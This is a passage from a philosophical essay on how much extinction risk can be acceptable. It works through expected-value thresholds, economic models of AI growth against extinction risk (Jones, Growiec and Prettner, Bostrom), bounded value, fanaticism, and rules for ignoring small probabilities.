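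Acting: (1 − p)B − pL

Refraining: −qL.

Acting has the higher expected value when (1 − p)B − pL is greater than −qL. Moving every term with p to one side gives B + qL > p(B + L), so the act is worth it when

p < (B + qL)/(B + L).

If refraining were perfectly safe, q would be zero and the threshold would be B/(B + L). If L is a million times B, the threshold is about one in a million. It falls as L grows, but no finite L brings it to zero.

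With some background risk, the threshold falls towards q instead. The table gives the highest acceptable total risk for a benefit of 1.

| Loss from extinction | No background risk | Background risk of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 0.1% | about 1.10% |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.0001% | about 1.0001% |
| 1,000,000,000 | about 0.0000001% | about 1.0000001% |

A very large finite loss therefore forbids raising the extinction risk for ordinary gains, but it still permits some risks. Even in the bottom row, people may choose an act with a 1% chance of causing extinction if refraining is just as dangerous, and they should choose an act that lowers the total risk to 0.9% even if it brings no other benefit. As L grows, the formula approaches the lexical rule of minimising extinction risk first. But while L is finite, a big enough benefit can justify a small enough increase in risk, so a cure for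 every disease might be worth an extra one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction.

A benefit can justify increasing the risk by at most the threshold minus q, or (1 − q)B/(B + L). When q is small, this limit barely depends on q, so people can use the formula without knowing the background risk accurately, as long as they can estimate how much an act would change the risk and how large the benefit is compared with the loss.

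Weighing an act's benefits against the extinction risk it adds is hard because the result depends on how many future lives we count. Suppose an act would save 8 million lives. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, the act justifies up to about a one-in-a-thousand increase in extinction risk. If we also count 10²⁴ future lives that extinction would prevent, the limit is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁸.

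But the benefit may last as long as humanity does. Suppose the future is worth 10,000 years of present welfare. A single gain equal to 1% of one year's welfare justifies a risk of about one in a million. A gain of 1% in every future year is worth 100 years of present welfare and justifies a risk of almost 1%. In this second case, if the future were ten times as long, B and L would both be ten times as large and the threshold would stay the same, so a vast future makes the threshold tiny only for benefits that do not last.

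### One in a hundred billion billion

In *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction* (2009), Bruce Tonn derived numerical limits on acceptable extinction risk from three duties that present people owe to those who come after them. As their names suggest, the Fairness Criterion concerns how we may treat later generations, the Unfinished Business Criterion concerns what humanity has yet to accomplish, and the Maintaining Options Criterion concerns leaving our descendants free to choose their own course. All of the limits were at or below 10⁻²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion.

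Background risk is far higher than Tonn's figure of 10⁻²⁰. Growiec and Prettner suggest that humanity could probably expect to last at least a few hundred thousand years, and perhaps millions, if it faced only natural dangers. An expected lifespan of a million years means a yearly risk of one in a million. At that rate, a risk of 10⁻²⁰ builds up in less than a millionth of a second. If Tonn's figure were a limit on total risk, every option would exceed it, including doing nothing.

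Tonn's limit of 10⁻²⁰ makes more sense as a limit on the risk an act adds, but it is still stricter than expected value requires. If extinction would prevent 10²⁴ future lives, a risk of 10⁻²⁰ is an expected loss of 10,000 lives. Saving a million people would then justify a risk up to a hundred times Tonn's limit, even if every future person counted equally. It would also be impossible to show that a new medicine or power station adds less than 10⁻²⁰ to the extinction risk.

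Tonn and Stiefel (2014), in *Human extinction risk and uncertainty*, considered what to do when the risk is above the acceptable level. They described six levels of action, from doing nothing to an extreme war footing in which whole economies are organised around reducing the risk. These levels suit a world where the risk already exceeds the limit, because the response can vary with the size of the danger.

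### Growth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones derives acceptable extinction risks by asking how valuable faster economic growth would have to be to justify them. He compares the growth with the risk by putting a value on a year of life. In the United States, that value is about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year.

In the first of two models, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year that it runs, but each year also carries a 1% risk of extinction. Extinction in this model is a loss worth six times consumption, so a 1% risk is an expected loss of 6% of consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so the AI should run. If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, and the AI should never start. The gain equals the expected loss at a yearly risk of about 1.7%.

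As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so eventually they should switch the AI off. How soon depends on their risk aversion, the η in Weitzman's utility function. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so welfare can grow without limit. Jones finds that people should then run the AI for 40 years if it carries a 1% extinction risk each year. Their consumption would rise 55-fold, and they would face a total extinction risk of about 33%.

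At a risk aversion of 2, the utility of consuming c is

u(c) = 7 − 1/c,

where today's American average is c = 1 and death has a utility of zero. Utility is 6 today and can never reach 7, however rich people become. They should run the AI for only four and a half years, for a gain of 57% in consumption and a total risk of about 4%. At a risk aversion of 3, the upper limit is 6.5 and the acceptable risk is about 2%.

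The limit on utility keeps the acceptable risk low even if AI could make everyone infinitely rich at once. At a risk aversion of 2, this would raise utility by at most 1 (B), while extinction would lower it by 6 (L), so the threshold is one in seven, or about 14%. The true threshold is lower because consumption would also grow without AI, bringing part of the gain anyway.

Jones's second model includes this ordinary growth, at 2% a year. Launching the AI carries a single, immediate extinction risk. If humanity survives, the AI either raises growth to 10% a year or makes consumption infinite straight away. It may also cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest acceptable risk in each case.

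| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

At a risk aversion of 2 or 3, lower mortality matters far more than wealth, because longer lives do not lose their value in the way that extra possessions do. In slides for a later talk, Jones (2025) remarks that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, and that only the total risk of death matters, whether it comes from cancer or AI. The model discounts the future at 2% a year, partly because people may die. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. That gain justifies an extinction risk of up to one quarter, which accounts for most of the 26.5% in the bottom row.

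A commenter on *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth* complains that the conclusion is built into the assumptions, since people who care little about wonderful futures will not give up much to achieve them. This is a fair description of the model, because the low figures in the first two columns come from a limit on how good life can get rather than from any special badness of extinction. But Jones also shows that without this limit, at a risk aversion of 1 or less, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. He finds this result unappealing.

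### A stricter estimate and a looser one

The acceptable risk in later models ranges from a fraction of 1% to 97%. In an April 2026 version of their paper, Growiec and Prettner suppose that AI would raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. With a risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, they find that a benevolent planner should develop the AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. The threshold is 45% at a risk aversion of 1 and about 0.001% at 2.

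The figure of 0.28% is much lower than Jones's results mainly because of how the model values life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. At a risk aversion of 1.5, present utility is already 99.5% of the maximum, so growth can add almost nothing. A year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption, whereas Jones used a multiple of six. If we use Jones's multiple in their model and change nothing else, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%. Jones's multiple is better supported, but the evidence for it comes from small risks to individuals and may be a poor guide to how people value everyone's survival.

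Bostrom's estimate is much more permissive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people who already exist, and assumes that they have 40 years left to live on average. A successful superintelligence might cure ageing and keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it raises life expectancy if

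(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any p below about 97%. If the technology added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%.

These figures give every year of life equal value. Discounting future years at 3% would lower the first from 97% to about 44%. Bostrom also concedes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, although accepting and refusing give the same expected number of years. The calculation shows when launching would lengthen the average life, but Bostrom says it does not by itself imply any particular policy.

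Even a risk below the threshold may be worth avoiding, because the formula only compares acting with refraining, and people may also be able to act later or more safely. In Growiec and Prettner's model with a risk aversion of 1, the planner would accept a 45% risk if the only alternative were to go without AI, but would also give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk. These choices are consistent because AI's benefits in the model are large enough to justify both accepting a high risk to get them and giving up a lot to reduce that risk.

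In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) makes a similar calculation for living people. At the value US policymakers place on a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person. Spread over two decades, that amount could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending reduces the risk. In most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

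Waiting is another way to reduce the risk. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient who might postpone an operation until surgeons become more skilled, but who could die in the meantime. When safety research makes steady progress, the best delay in Bostrom's models is usually a few years at most. In many of these models, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause briefly before using it, on the assumption that researchers learn fastest once they have the real system to study.

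### What changes if future people count

These estimates depend mainly on people now alive and their near descendants. Bostrom leaves future generations out. Jones's second model includes them, but at its discount rate of 2%, half of the weight falls on the next 35 years. Growiec and Prettner also calculate that the AI would still be worth building if extinction were certain to follow, as long as it came at least 196 years after the AI took over. At a discount rate of 3%, everything after that date carries only about 0.28% of the total weight, so losing it for certain counts the same as a 0.28% chance of losing everything immediately.

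Jones finds that if AI brings infinite consumption but does not reduce mortality, the acceptable risk falls as the future counts for more. A lower discount rate cuts it from 7.1% to 3.1% at a risk aversion of 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% at a risk aversion of 3. As the discount rate approaches zero, so does the acceptable risk. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the upper limit of utility anyway, so getting there sooner with AI is only a temporary gain, while extinction would cost them the whole future.

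If AI also halves mortality, giving the future more weight has the opposite effect and raises the acceptable risk above 90%. The model keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths mean a permanently larger population, which makes the future about eleven times as valuable in Jones's example. Jones also gives an example without permanent growth, in which the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long. The population doubles, and someone who adds up everyone's welfare would accept an extinction risk of up to 50%.

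But if the world can support only a fixed number of people, doubling their lifespans halves the number of births. The total number of years lived stays the same, so this reason for accepting the risk disappears. Ng's limits on matter suggest that population cannot grow forever, so the 90% figure should not guide anyone who cares about the very long run. Longer lives might still be better than a succession of short ones, but that would need a separate argument.

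Future people also make extinction different from an equal number of separate deaths. Jones treats a certainty that 10% of the population will die as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone will, and acknowledges that many people would disagree. Growiec and Prettner (2025) explain in *The Paradox of Doom* that a purely selfish person has no reason to distinguish the two, but someone who cares about descendants does, because births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. Taking descendants into account would lower Jones's cut-offs, including those that count a cure for cancer as compensation for the risk from AI.

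Counting future people can greatly change how long a delay is justified. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, which comes to 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. Suppose that AI would prevent all these deaths. If only living people count, a year's delay saves lives on balance when it lowers the extinction risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If we also count 10²⁴ future lives that extinction would prevent, a reduction of one in ten quadrillion is enough. Bostrom mentions his earlier work showing that very long delays can be best when possible future people count. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct view overall.

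Someone who gives the future this much weight should compare total extinction risks, since the threshold is then almost equal to q. AI might lower the total by protecting humanity from other dangers. Growiec and Prettner think that nuclear and biological weapons shorten humanity's expected lifespan to perhaps a tenth or a hundredth of what it would be with natural dangers alone. If that leaves 10,000 years, the background risk is about 1% a century. An AI that removed this risk for a century could carry a one-off risk of 1% without making extinction in that century more likely. Growiec and Prettner believe that the danger from AI is far greater than any background risk it might remove, and add that AI could raise the background risk by helping people design pathogens. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, however, finds that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for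 humanity. To choose between these conclusions, we need to estimate how much other danger AI would remove, and for how long.

### Who takes the risk and who benefits

The threshold formula uses the total benefit, B, regardless of who receives it or whether anyone has agreed to take part. The acceptable risk would be the same even if a company's shareholders received all of B and everyone else shared only the danger.

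People also have good reason to want different thresholds. If AI would give everyone 20 more years of life, then on Bostrom's method a person with 5 years left should accept a risk of up to 80%, but a person with 60 years left no more than 25%. Wealth matters too. In Jones's first model, with a risk aversion of 2, a year of AI is worth a risk of up to 4% to someone who consumes half the American average, but only about 0.8% to someone who consumes twice the average. A launch exposes all of them to the same risk. Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worst off would favour launching earlier, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain.

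In practice, a few people may decide for everyone. Growiec and Prettner expect the choice to fall to political leaders or the heads of AI companies, who seem unusually willing to take such risks and may feel that competition forces them to. Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, since one objector could block any risky project, and other people might die as a result. But an average over the whole population does not give those who would refuse the gamble a reason to accept it.

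The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019) that reasonable people may differ in how much weight they give to the worse outcomes of a gamble. She proposes that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk are unknown, we should presume that they give those outcomes as much weight as any reasonable person could. We should therefore take a risk for them only if all reasonable people would take it. This rule is less rigid than a ban because better outcomes still count.

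Buchak illustrates such caution by giving the best outcome a weight equal to the square of its probability, and the worse outcomes the rest. If B is 1, L is 1,000 and refraining is safe, acting is worth it when

(1 − p)² × 1,001 > 1,000,

so the highest acceptable risk is about 0.05%, half of what expected value allows. With a background risk of 1%, the highest acceptable total is about 1.05% instead of 1.10%. Caution of this kind lowers the threshold without reducing it to zero.

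Choosing the values of B and L raises the same problem of deciding for others. Cremer and Kemp (2024) object in *Democratising Risk* that existential risk researchers speak for humanity as a whole while relying largely on utilitarian and longtermist values that most people do not share. This objection applies both to a threshold that depends on 10²⁴ future lives and to one that ignores future people. A public vote could make the choice more legitimate, but future generations could not take part.

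Ekeli argues that future people will have the same basic physical needs as we do, so we can be responsible for avoidable damage to the resources that meet those needs. This is a strong objection to leaving survivors a ruined world. It applies less easily to extinction, which would leave no future people with unmet needs. People alive now can object that someone risked their lives without their consent, but if future people count against taking the risk, it must be because of the value their lives would have had.

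## What does it cost to put a limit on value?

Calling extinction a finite loss means that an ordinary number can express how bad it is. This doesn't settle how large the number is or whether something else could be worse. Saying that value is bounded is a stronger claim, because it means that value has upper and lower limits that no outcome can pass, however vast or long-lasting.

Even finite losses can dominate a decision when nothing limits their size, as in the St Petersburg gamble and Pascal's mugging. That cannot happen on a bounded scale. If the worst possible loss counts as 1, the expected loss from any act lies between 0 and 1, because it is an average of numbers in that range. A bound also solves the problems raised by Weitzman's fat tails and by the slight chance that new physics would allow an endless future.

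### How a bounded scale works

A simple bounded function for losses is

D(x) = 1 − e^(−x/k).

Here x is the number of lives lost in a disaster, including future lives it prevents, and k sets how quickly the badness D approaches its limit of 1. In the table, k is a trillion.

| Lives lost | Badness |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.001 |
| 8 billion | 0.008 |
| 1 trillion | 0.632 |
| 10 trillion | 0.99995 |
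| 10²⁴ | almost exactly 1 |

The badness of losing up to a few billion lives is nearly proportional to the number lost, with each life counting for about a trillionth. Since the total can never exceed 1, no disaster counts for more than about a trillion times as much as a single death.

The donor described earlier cut the extinction risk by one in a quadrillion, which saved an expected billion lives when 10²⁴ future lives counted in full. On the bounded scale, the donation is worth a quadrillionth of 1, or about a thousandth of a life, so saving one person for certain would be far better. Raising the number of future lives to 10¹⁰⁰ would make no difference. On the same scale, a St Petersburg gamble that could take 2 lives, 4 lives, 8 lives and so on is about as bad as losing 40 lives for certain.

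With k at a trillion, a 3% chance of losing 10²⁴ lives is as bad as the certain loss of about 30 billion, so a bounded scale gives no reason to dismiss risks as large as those in the ordinary forecasts about AI. But it does set a minimum for the threshold of acceptable risk. A benefit as good as saving a billion lives justifies adding up to about 0.1% to the extinction risk, however long the future might be.

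The weak point is that there is no obvious value for k. If k were a quadrillion, the donation would be worth a whole life instead of a thousandth of one. Weitzman's floor under consumption had the same weakness.

### Near the limit

Once the badness of a loss is near the limit, making the loss much larger hardly makes it worse. In the table, a disaster that ends a civilization with 10²⁴ future lives is only 0.00005 worse than the loss of 10 trillion lives. That difference is smaller than the badness of the first 50 million deaths.

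A limit on badness can favour gambles with far more expected deaths. Suppose we must choose between losing 10 trillion lives for certain and taking a 99.99% chance of losing 10²⁴. The certain loss has a badness of 0.99995 and the gamble 0.9999, so the gamble is better, although its expected death toll is about a hundred billion times higher. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, consider this kind of risk-seeking especially hard to accept. They also doubt that badness has a limit, since an extra year of a bad life does not seem less bad because other bad years came before it. Most versions of utilitarianism put no limit on badness, and caring about equality or giving priority to the badly off would not automatically create one.

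One response is to apply the limit to how we make decisions instead of to value itself. Expected utility theory lets people choose by a bounded function even if they believe that every death is equally bad. This avoids saying that the ten-trillionth death matters less than the first, but it recommends the same gambles as a limit on value would. Giving extra weight to worse outcomes, as Buchak does, doesn't remove the need for a limit. If we square the probability of the better outcome, a one-in-a-million chance counts as one in a trillion, but a large enough prize still makes the gamble worth taking.

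### Fifty thousand trades

Refusing to limit value also has a drawback, which Beckstead and Thomas illustrate with a story. On your deathbed, God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you 10 years with probability 0.999. You accept. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

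One of three possible responses is to accept every trade, which leads to fanaticism. Fanaticism holds that for any finite benefit and any probability above zero, there is some greater finite benefit for which that probability of getting it is better than the first benefit for certain. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness. For losses, it holds that a certain loss, however great, is better than a tiny chance of some sufficiently greater loss.

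Another response is to refuse a ticket at some point, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. A bounded scale leads to this. If we use the same function for years of happy life, with k set to 1,000 years, the first few tickets have these expected values.

| Trades accepted | Years | Probability | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 0.001 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% | 0.010 |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% | 0.095 |
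| 3 | 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.630 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 99.6% | 0.996 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 99.5% | 0.995 |

Under this limit on value, you should stop after the fourth trade and turn down 90,000 extra years to avoid a 0.1% drop in the probability. A larger k would only move the stopping point.

The remaining response is to deny that "better than" is transitive. Each ticket is then better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first. Few people find this attractive, since someone with such preferences might trade all the way up the chain and then pay to swap the last ticket for the first.

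Timidity may look like the mildest of the three because 10,000 years is a lot to risk, so Beckstead and Thomas construct a case in which a timid theory gives up more to protect less. A raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. We can change it so that a win normally saves 10,000 but, in one win out of a hundred, saves only 999. That looks like a clear improvement. We can change it again so that a win normally saves 100,000 and occasionally 998. After a thousand such changes, the raffle offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory may rank this below the original raffle. If so, it must reject at least one change that, after a win, would almost certainly multiply the number saved by ten and would at worst save one person fewer. Rejecting such a change seems too cautious even for someone who dislikes long shots.

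### Lives that nobody can affect

So far we have applied the function to each loss separately, but the result depends on how we group the losses. A loss of 5 trillion lives scores 0.993. A second loss of the same size also scores 0.993 if we measure it alone, but adds less than 0.007 if we measure the two together. To avoid this, we could apply the limit to the value of the whole history of the world, and measure a loss by how much it lowers that total. But the total includes people in the distant past and perhaps in distant galaxies, whom we cannot affect.

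Let x now be the number of good lives in all of history, and 1 − e^(−x/k) the value of that history. If we learn that 50 trillion happy people once lived in another galaxy, every difference we can make shrinks by the same factor, e⁻⁵⁰, so the discovery doesn't change how our options rank. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, uses a function of this kind to show that value can be limited without making known facts about distant lives relevant to our choices.

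But the function limits losses only if history is good on balance. If miserable lives count as negative, x can fall below zero, where the function falls without limit. To set a lower limit as well, we have to bend the curve the other way for negative totals, for example by using its mirror image. Known facts about the past then do matter. Suppose we can either create a trillion good lives for certain or take a 50% chance of creating 3 trillion. With k at a trillion and a history that is otherwise neutral, the certain option is better, by 0.63 to 0.48. If the past contained as much misery as 5 trillion good lives contain good, the gamble would be better, so we would have to study ancient history to decide what to do now.

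Uncertainty about distant lives causes trouble even when nobody is miserable. Beckstead and Thomas compare two options in a case like this, where n is 50 trillion lives and N is a trillion times n. Whatever we do, a distant galaxy contains n lives in the first situation and none in the others.

| | Probability 50% | Probability one in 2 trillion | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant galaxy | n | 0 | 0 |
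| Option B adds | 0 | n | 0 |
| Option C adds | N | 0 | 0 |

Option C creates a trillion times as many lives as B, with a trillion times the probability. But it creates them only when the distant galaxy has already brought the total close to the limit, so on the bounded scale it adds about 10⁻²² to the expected value. B adds about 5 × 10⁻¹³, which is billions of times more.

A limit on value can also encourage the long shots that people hoped it would discourage. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, the historians of a utopia believe that life has always been wonderful, but cannot rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the official history is true. Another would benefit a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. If the official history contains 50 trillion good lives, and the conspiracy has a probability of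 one in a billion and would mean that the past was neutral on balance, then benefiting ten people under the second policy is worth about 5,000 times as much as benefiting ten billion under the first.

### The case for fanaticism

Some philosophers conclude that fanaticism is the least bad option. *In defence of fanaticism* compares two charities. A $2,000 donation to the first will certainly prevent a death from malaria. The second studies how to run minds on an exotic form of matter in the far future, and the same donation has a minute chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson, the paper's author, admits that preferring the second charity seems wrong, but argues that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor evidence. In one experiment, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would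 pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

Wilkinson argues that multiplying all the stakes by the same number should not change which option is better. A bounded scale breaks this rule. With k at a trillion, a 50% chance of saving 300 billion lives is better than saving 100 billion for certain, but if both numbers of lives are ten times larger, the certain option is better. Theories that keep the rule and still reject fanaticism have a different problem. They imply that, for some pair of almost identical probabilities, no prize at the lower probability, however great, is better than even a trivial prize at the higher one.

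Wilkinson's strongest argument concerns the ancient Indus Valley, about which historians know little. Suppose you would prefer a safe option to a long shot if you knew how good or bad life there was, whatever the answer. Tarsney's work on background uncertainty implies that if you are unsure enough about the answer, the long shot can stochastically dominate the safe option once you include the valley in the total. You should then choose the long shot, even though you know that after years of research you would prefer the safe option, whatever the research revealed. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

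Russell shows that the principles behind these arguments cannot all be true. One such principle is that lives we cannot affect never matter to a choice. Suppose a St Petersburg lottery, W, creates w happy lives, where w is 2, 4, 8 and so on with the usual probabilities. Lotteries X and Y also depend on one extra coin toss.

| | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| W | w | w |
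| X | 1 | 2w − 1 |
| Y | 2w − 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 2w | 2w |

X creates 1, 3, 7 and so on lives with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each number is one lower than the number W creates with the same probability, so W is better than X. W is better than Y for the same reason. If distant lives never matter, running W both here and in a distant galaxy must be better than running X here and Y there. But both arrangements create exactly 2w lives, however the coins land.

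The argument about the Indus Valley has a similar flaw. It relies on the principle that if one option would not be better than another whatever we might learn, it is not better now. Fanaticism violates that principle because it allows a gamble like the St Petersburg game to be better than every one of its possible results. Someone with a ticket for such a gamble knows before the draw that they would want to exchange any result for a new ticket.

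If we restrict the principles to gambles with finitely many outcomes, arguments for fanaticism work again. But Russell sees no obvious reason why distant lives should be irrelevant only in those cases. He also points out that a bounded scale can keep the general principles if we give our own part of the universe and the rest of it separate limits. But once either part is near its limit, no improvement there can make up for a large loss in the other. Russell does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and that seems the right response to these two arguments.

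### Two islands

Kowalczyk gives a simpler argument in *Saving Fanaticism*. A volcano threatens two islands, and you have the only rescue boat. You can certainly reach the small island, where one person lives. Four people live on the large island, but you have only a 1/3 chance of getting there. Suppose you have lost the address book and don't know which of the five lives alone. Each has a 1/5 chance of being on the small island, so going there gives each of them a 1/5, or 3/15, chance of rescue. Going to the large island gives each of them a 4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15 chance. Going to the large island is therefore better for everyone, and since it does not matter who is saved, it must still be better when you know the addresses.

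If there are n people on the small island and m on the large one, and the probability of reaching the large one is p, the same reasoning favours the large island whenever p × m is greater than n. This is fanaticism, at least about rescues, because however small p is, the reasoning favours the large island if m is large enough.

The argument is a serious objection to bounded value. Suppose the islands are planets, with a trillion people on one and 1,000 trillion on the other, and a rescuer has a 50% chance of reaching the larger. With k at a trillion, saving the smaller planet scores 0.63 and trying for the larger scores 0.5. But if nobody knows who lives where, going to the smaller planet gives each person about a 0.1% chance of rescue, while trying for the larger gives each about 50%. The option with the higher score on the bounded scale is therefore far worse for every person.

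Kowalczyk's principles also conflict when infinitely many people might need rescue. He describes an infinite row of people and two plans that save equal numbers with equal probabilities, yet one plan gives everyone in the row a better chance. He replies that "better" may have no settled meaning in such cases. He compares this to Galileo's puzzle about whether there are as many square numbers as whole numbers. The answer depends on how we extend "as many" to infinite collections. This is a reasonable defence, because all the sensible ways of extending "better" could still give the same answers about ordinary rescues.

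He also explains why people may be right to distrust particular long shots even if fanaticism is true. Suppose an expert says that a donation has one chance in 80 quadrillion of saving 100 quadrillion lives. The expected number of lives saved is 1.25. But if the estimated probability could be wrong by just one in 100 quadrillion, the true figure may be anywhere between 0.25 and 2.25, so nobody can tell whether the donation is better than saving one life for certain.

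An online *Summary* of Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes a middle position, permissivism, on which people may decline to rank some long shots against safe options. They can then refuse to give up everything for a tiny chance of a vast good without having to reject every such chance.

### Ignoring small probabilities

An alternative to limiting value is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of it. Smith argues that people cannot work with exact probabilities, so a rule that lets them ignore outcomes with a probability of zero must also let them ignore outcomes with a probability of almost zero. Wilkinson objects that the new rule would need the same leeway. If we may ignore probabilities below one in a million, we may also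 ignore those below two in a million, then three, until we may ignore everything.

Monton argues that expected value is a guide to the long run, but people live only once. Wilkinson answers that countless people make moral decisions, so their long shots will do good on average. That answer works better for donations than for extinction risks, because if one gamble ends the species, nobody is left to win the others.

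A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as one outcome. Suppose the threshold for ignoring an outcome is a probability of one in a million, and humanity has a 1% chance of dying out in the next hundred years. If we count extinction on each particular day as a separate outcome, and each day is equally dangerous, each outcome has a probability below one in three million. We could therefore ignore the whole 1% risk.

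Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ordering outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends, except to break ties. Outcomes in which extinction happens on different days all lie at the same end, so their probabilities add up to 1% and count. But the repaired rule still gives absurd results for probabilities close to the threshold. If the threshold is one in a million, a risk of extinction just under one in a million would be preferable to a slightly higher risk, just over the threshold, of a single death.

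Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, raises a further problem for moral rules that apply only above a threshold. Suppose an act is forbidden if its extinction risk exceeds one in a million, and two useful experiments each carry an independent risk of 0.9 in a million. Each is permissible whether or not the other goes ahead. Together they carry a risk of 1.8 in a million, so doing both is forbidden. This conflicts with a principle Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong".

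The natural reply is to apply the threshold to the whole series of acts. Huemer tests this on criminal trials, under a rule that nobody may take more than a certain risk of punishing an innocent person. Even if courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of that limit, the combined risk from millions of trials will far exceed it. If each jury must count the risks taken by other juries, the standard of proof must rise towards certainty as trials go on, while if jurors count only their own, the standard depends on how often they have served. Laboratories would face the same choice. A thousand experiments, each with a risk of 0.9 in a million, add up to a risk of nearly 0.1%, and the rule must either forbid later experiments because of earlier ones or leave the total risk unlimited.

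Huemer also considers a limit on the risk to each individual. This limit would allow a commander to destroy one of ten cities if a computer picked it at random, since each resident would face only a 10% risk, but would forbid a shot with a 10.1% chance of killing one innocent person. It would not help with extinction, because everyone alive shares the same risk. His own solution is to give every reason a finite weight and multiply it by its probability. Two equal small risks then count for about twice as much as one, which removes the problem. A bounded scale does this too, since it limits the stakes without changing the probabilities.

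### Limits or infinity

Neither remedy saves the infinite-loss argument. A bounded scale cannot include −∞, so adopting one means giving up the argument's first premise, and a small enough risk of extinction becomes worth taking for an ordinary benefit. Ignoring small probabilities contradicts the claim that no risk is too small to matter. It also does not help with larger risks. If extinction has a value of −∞, the two vaccines still tie, because both risks are above any likely threshold.

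People who reject both remedies may still have to give priority to infinite value. Beckstead and Thomas point out that someone who prefers a tiny chance of a vast but finite number of happy years to a guaranteed century should like the same tiny chance of endless happy years at least as much. Fanaticism about finite goods therefore leads to putting any chance of an infinite good ahead of every finite one, and the corresponding view about losses leads to a similar obsession with infinite evils. But this doesn't support banning particular acts, because the alternatives also carry chances of infinite good and evil.

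The approaches differ most in where they cause problems. Treating extinction as infinitely bad prevents us from choosing between two vaccines, the kind of decision a government might actually face. A bounded scale handles that choice easily and goes wrong mainly when the numbers are far beyond k or when distant lives affect the total. Kowalczyk's rescue makes these faults hard to dismiss. Ignoring small probabilities is worse, because it causes problems even with a thousand ordinary experiments. Accepting unlimited finite value avoids all of these problems, but then whichever remote possibility has the largest stake can determine our decisions.
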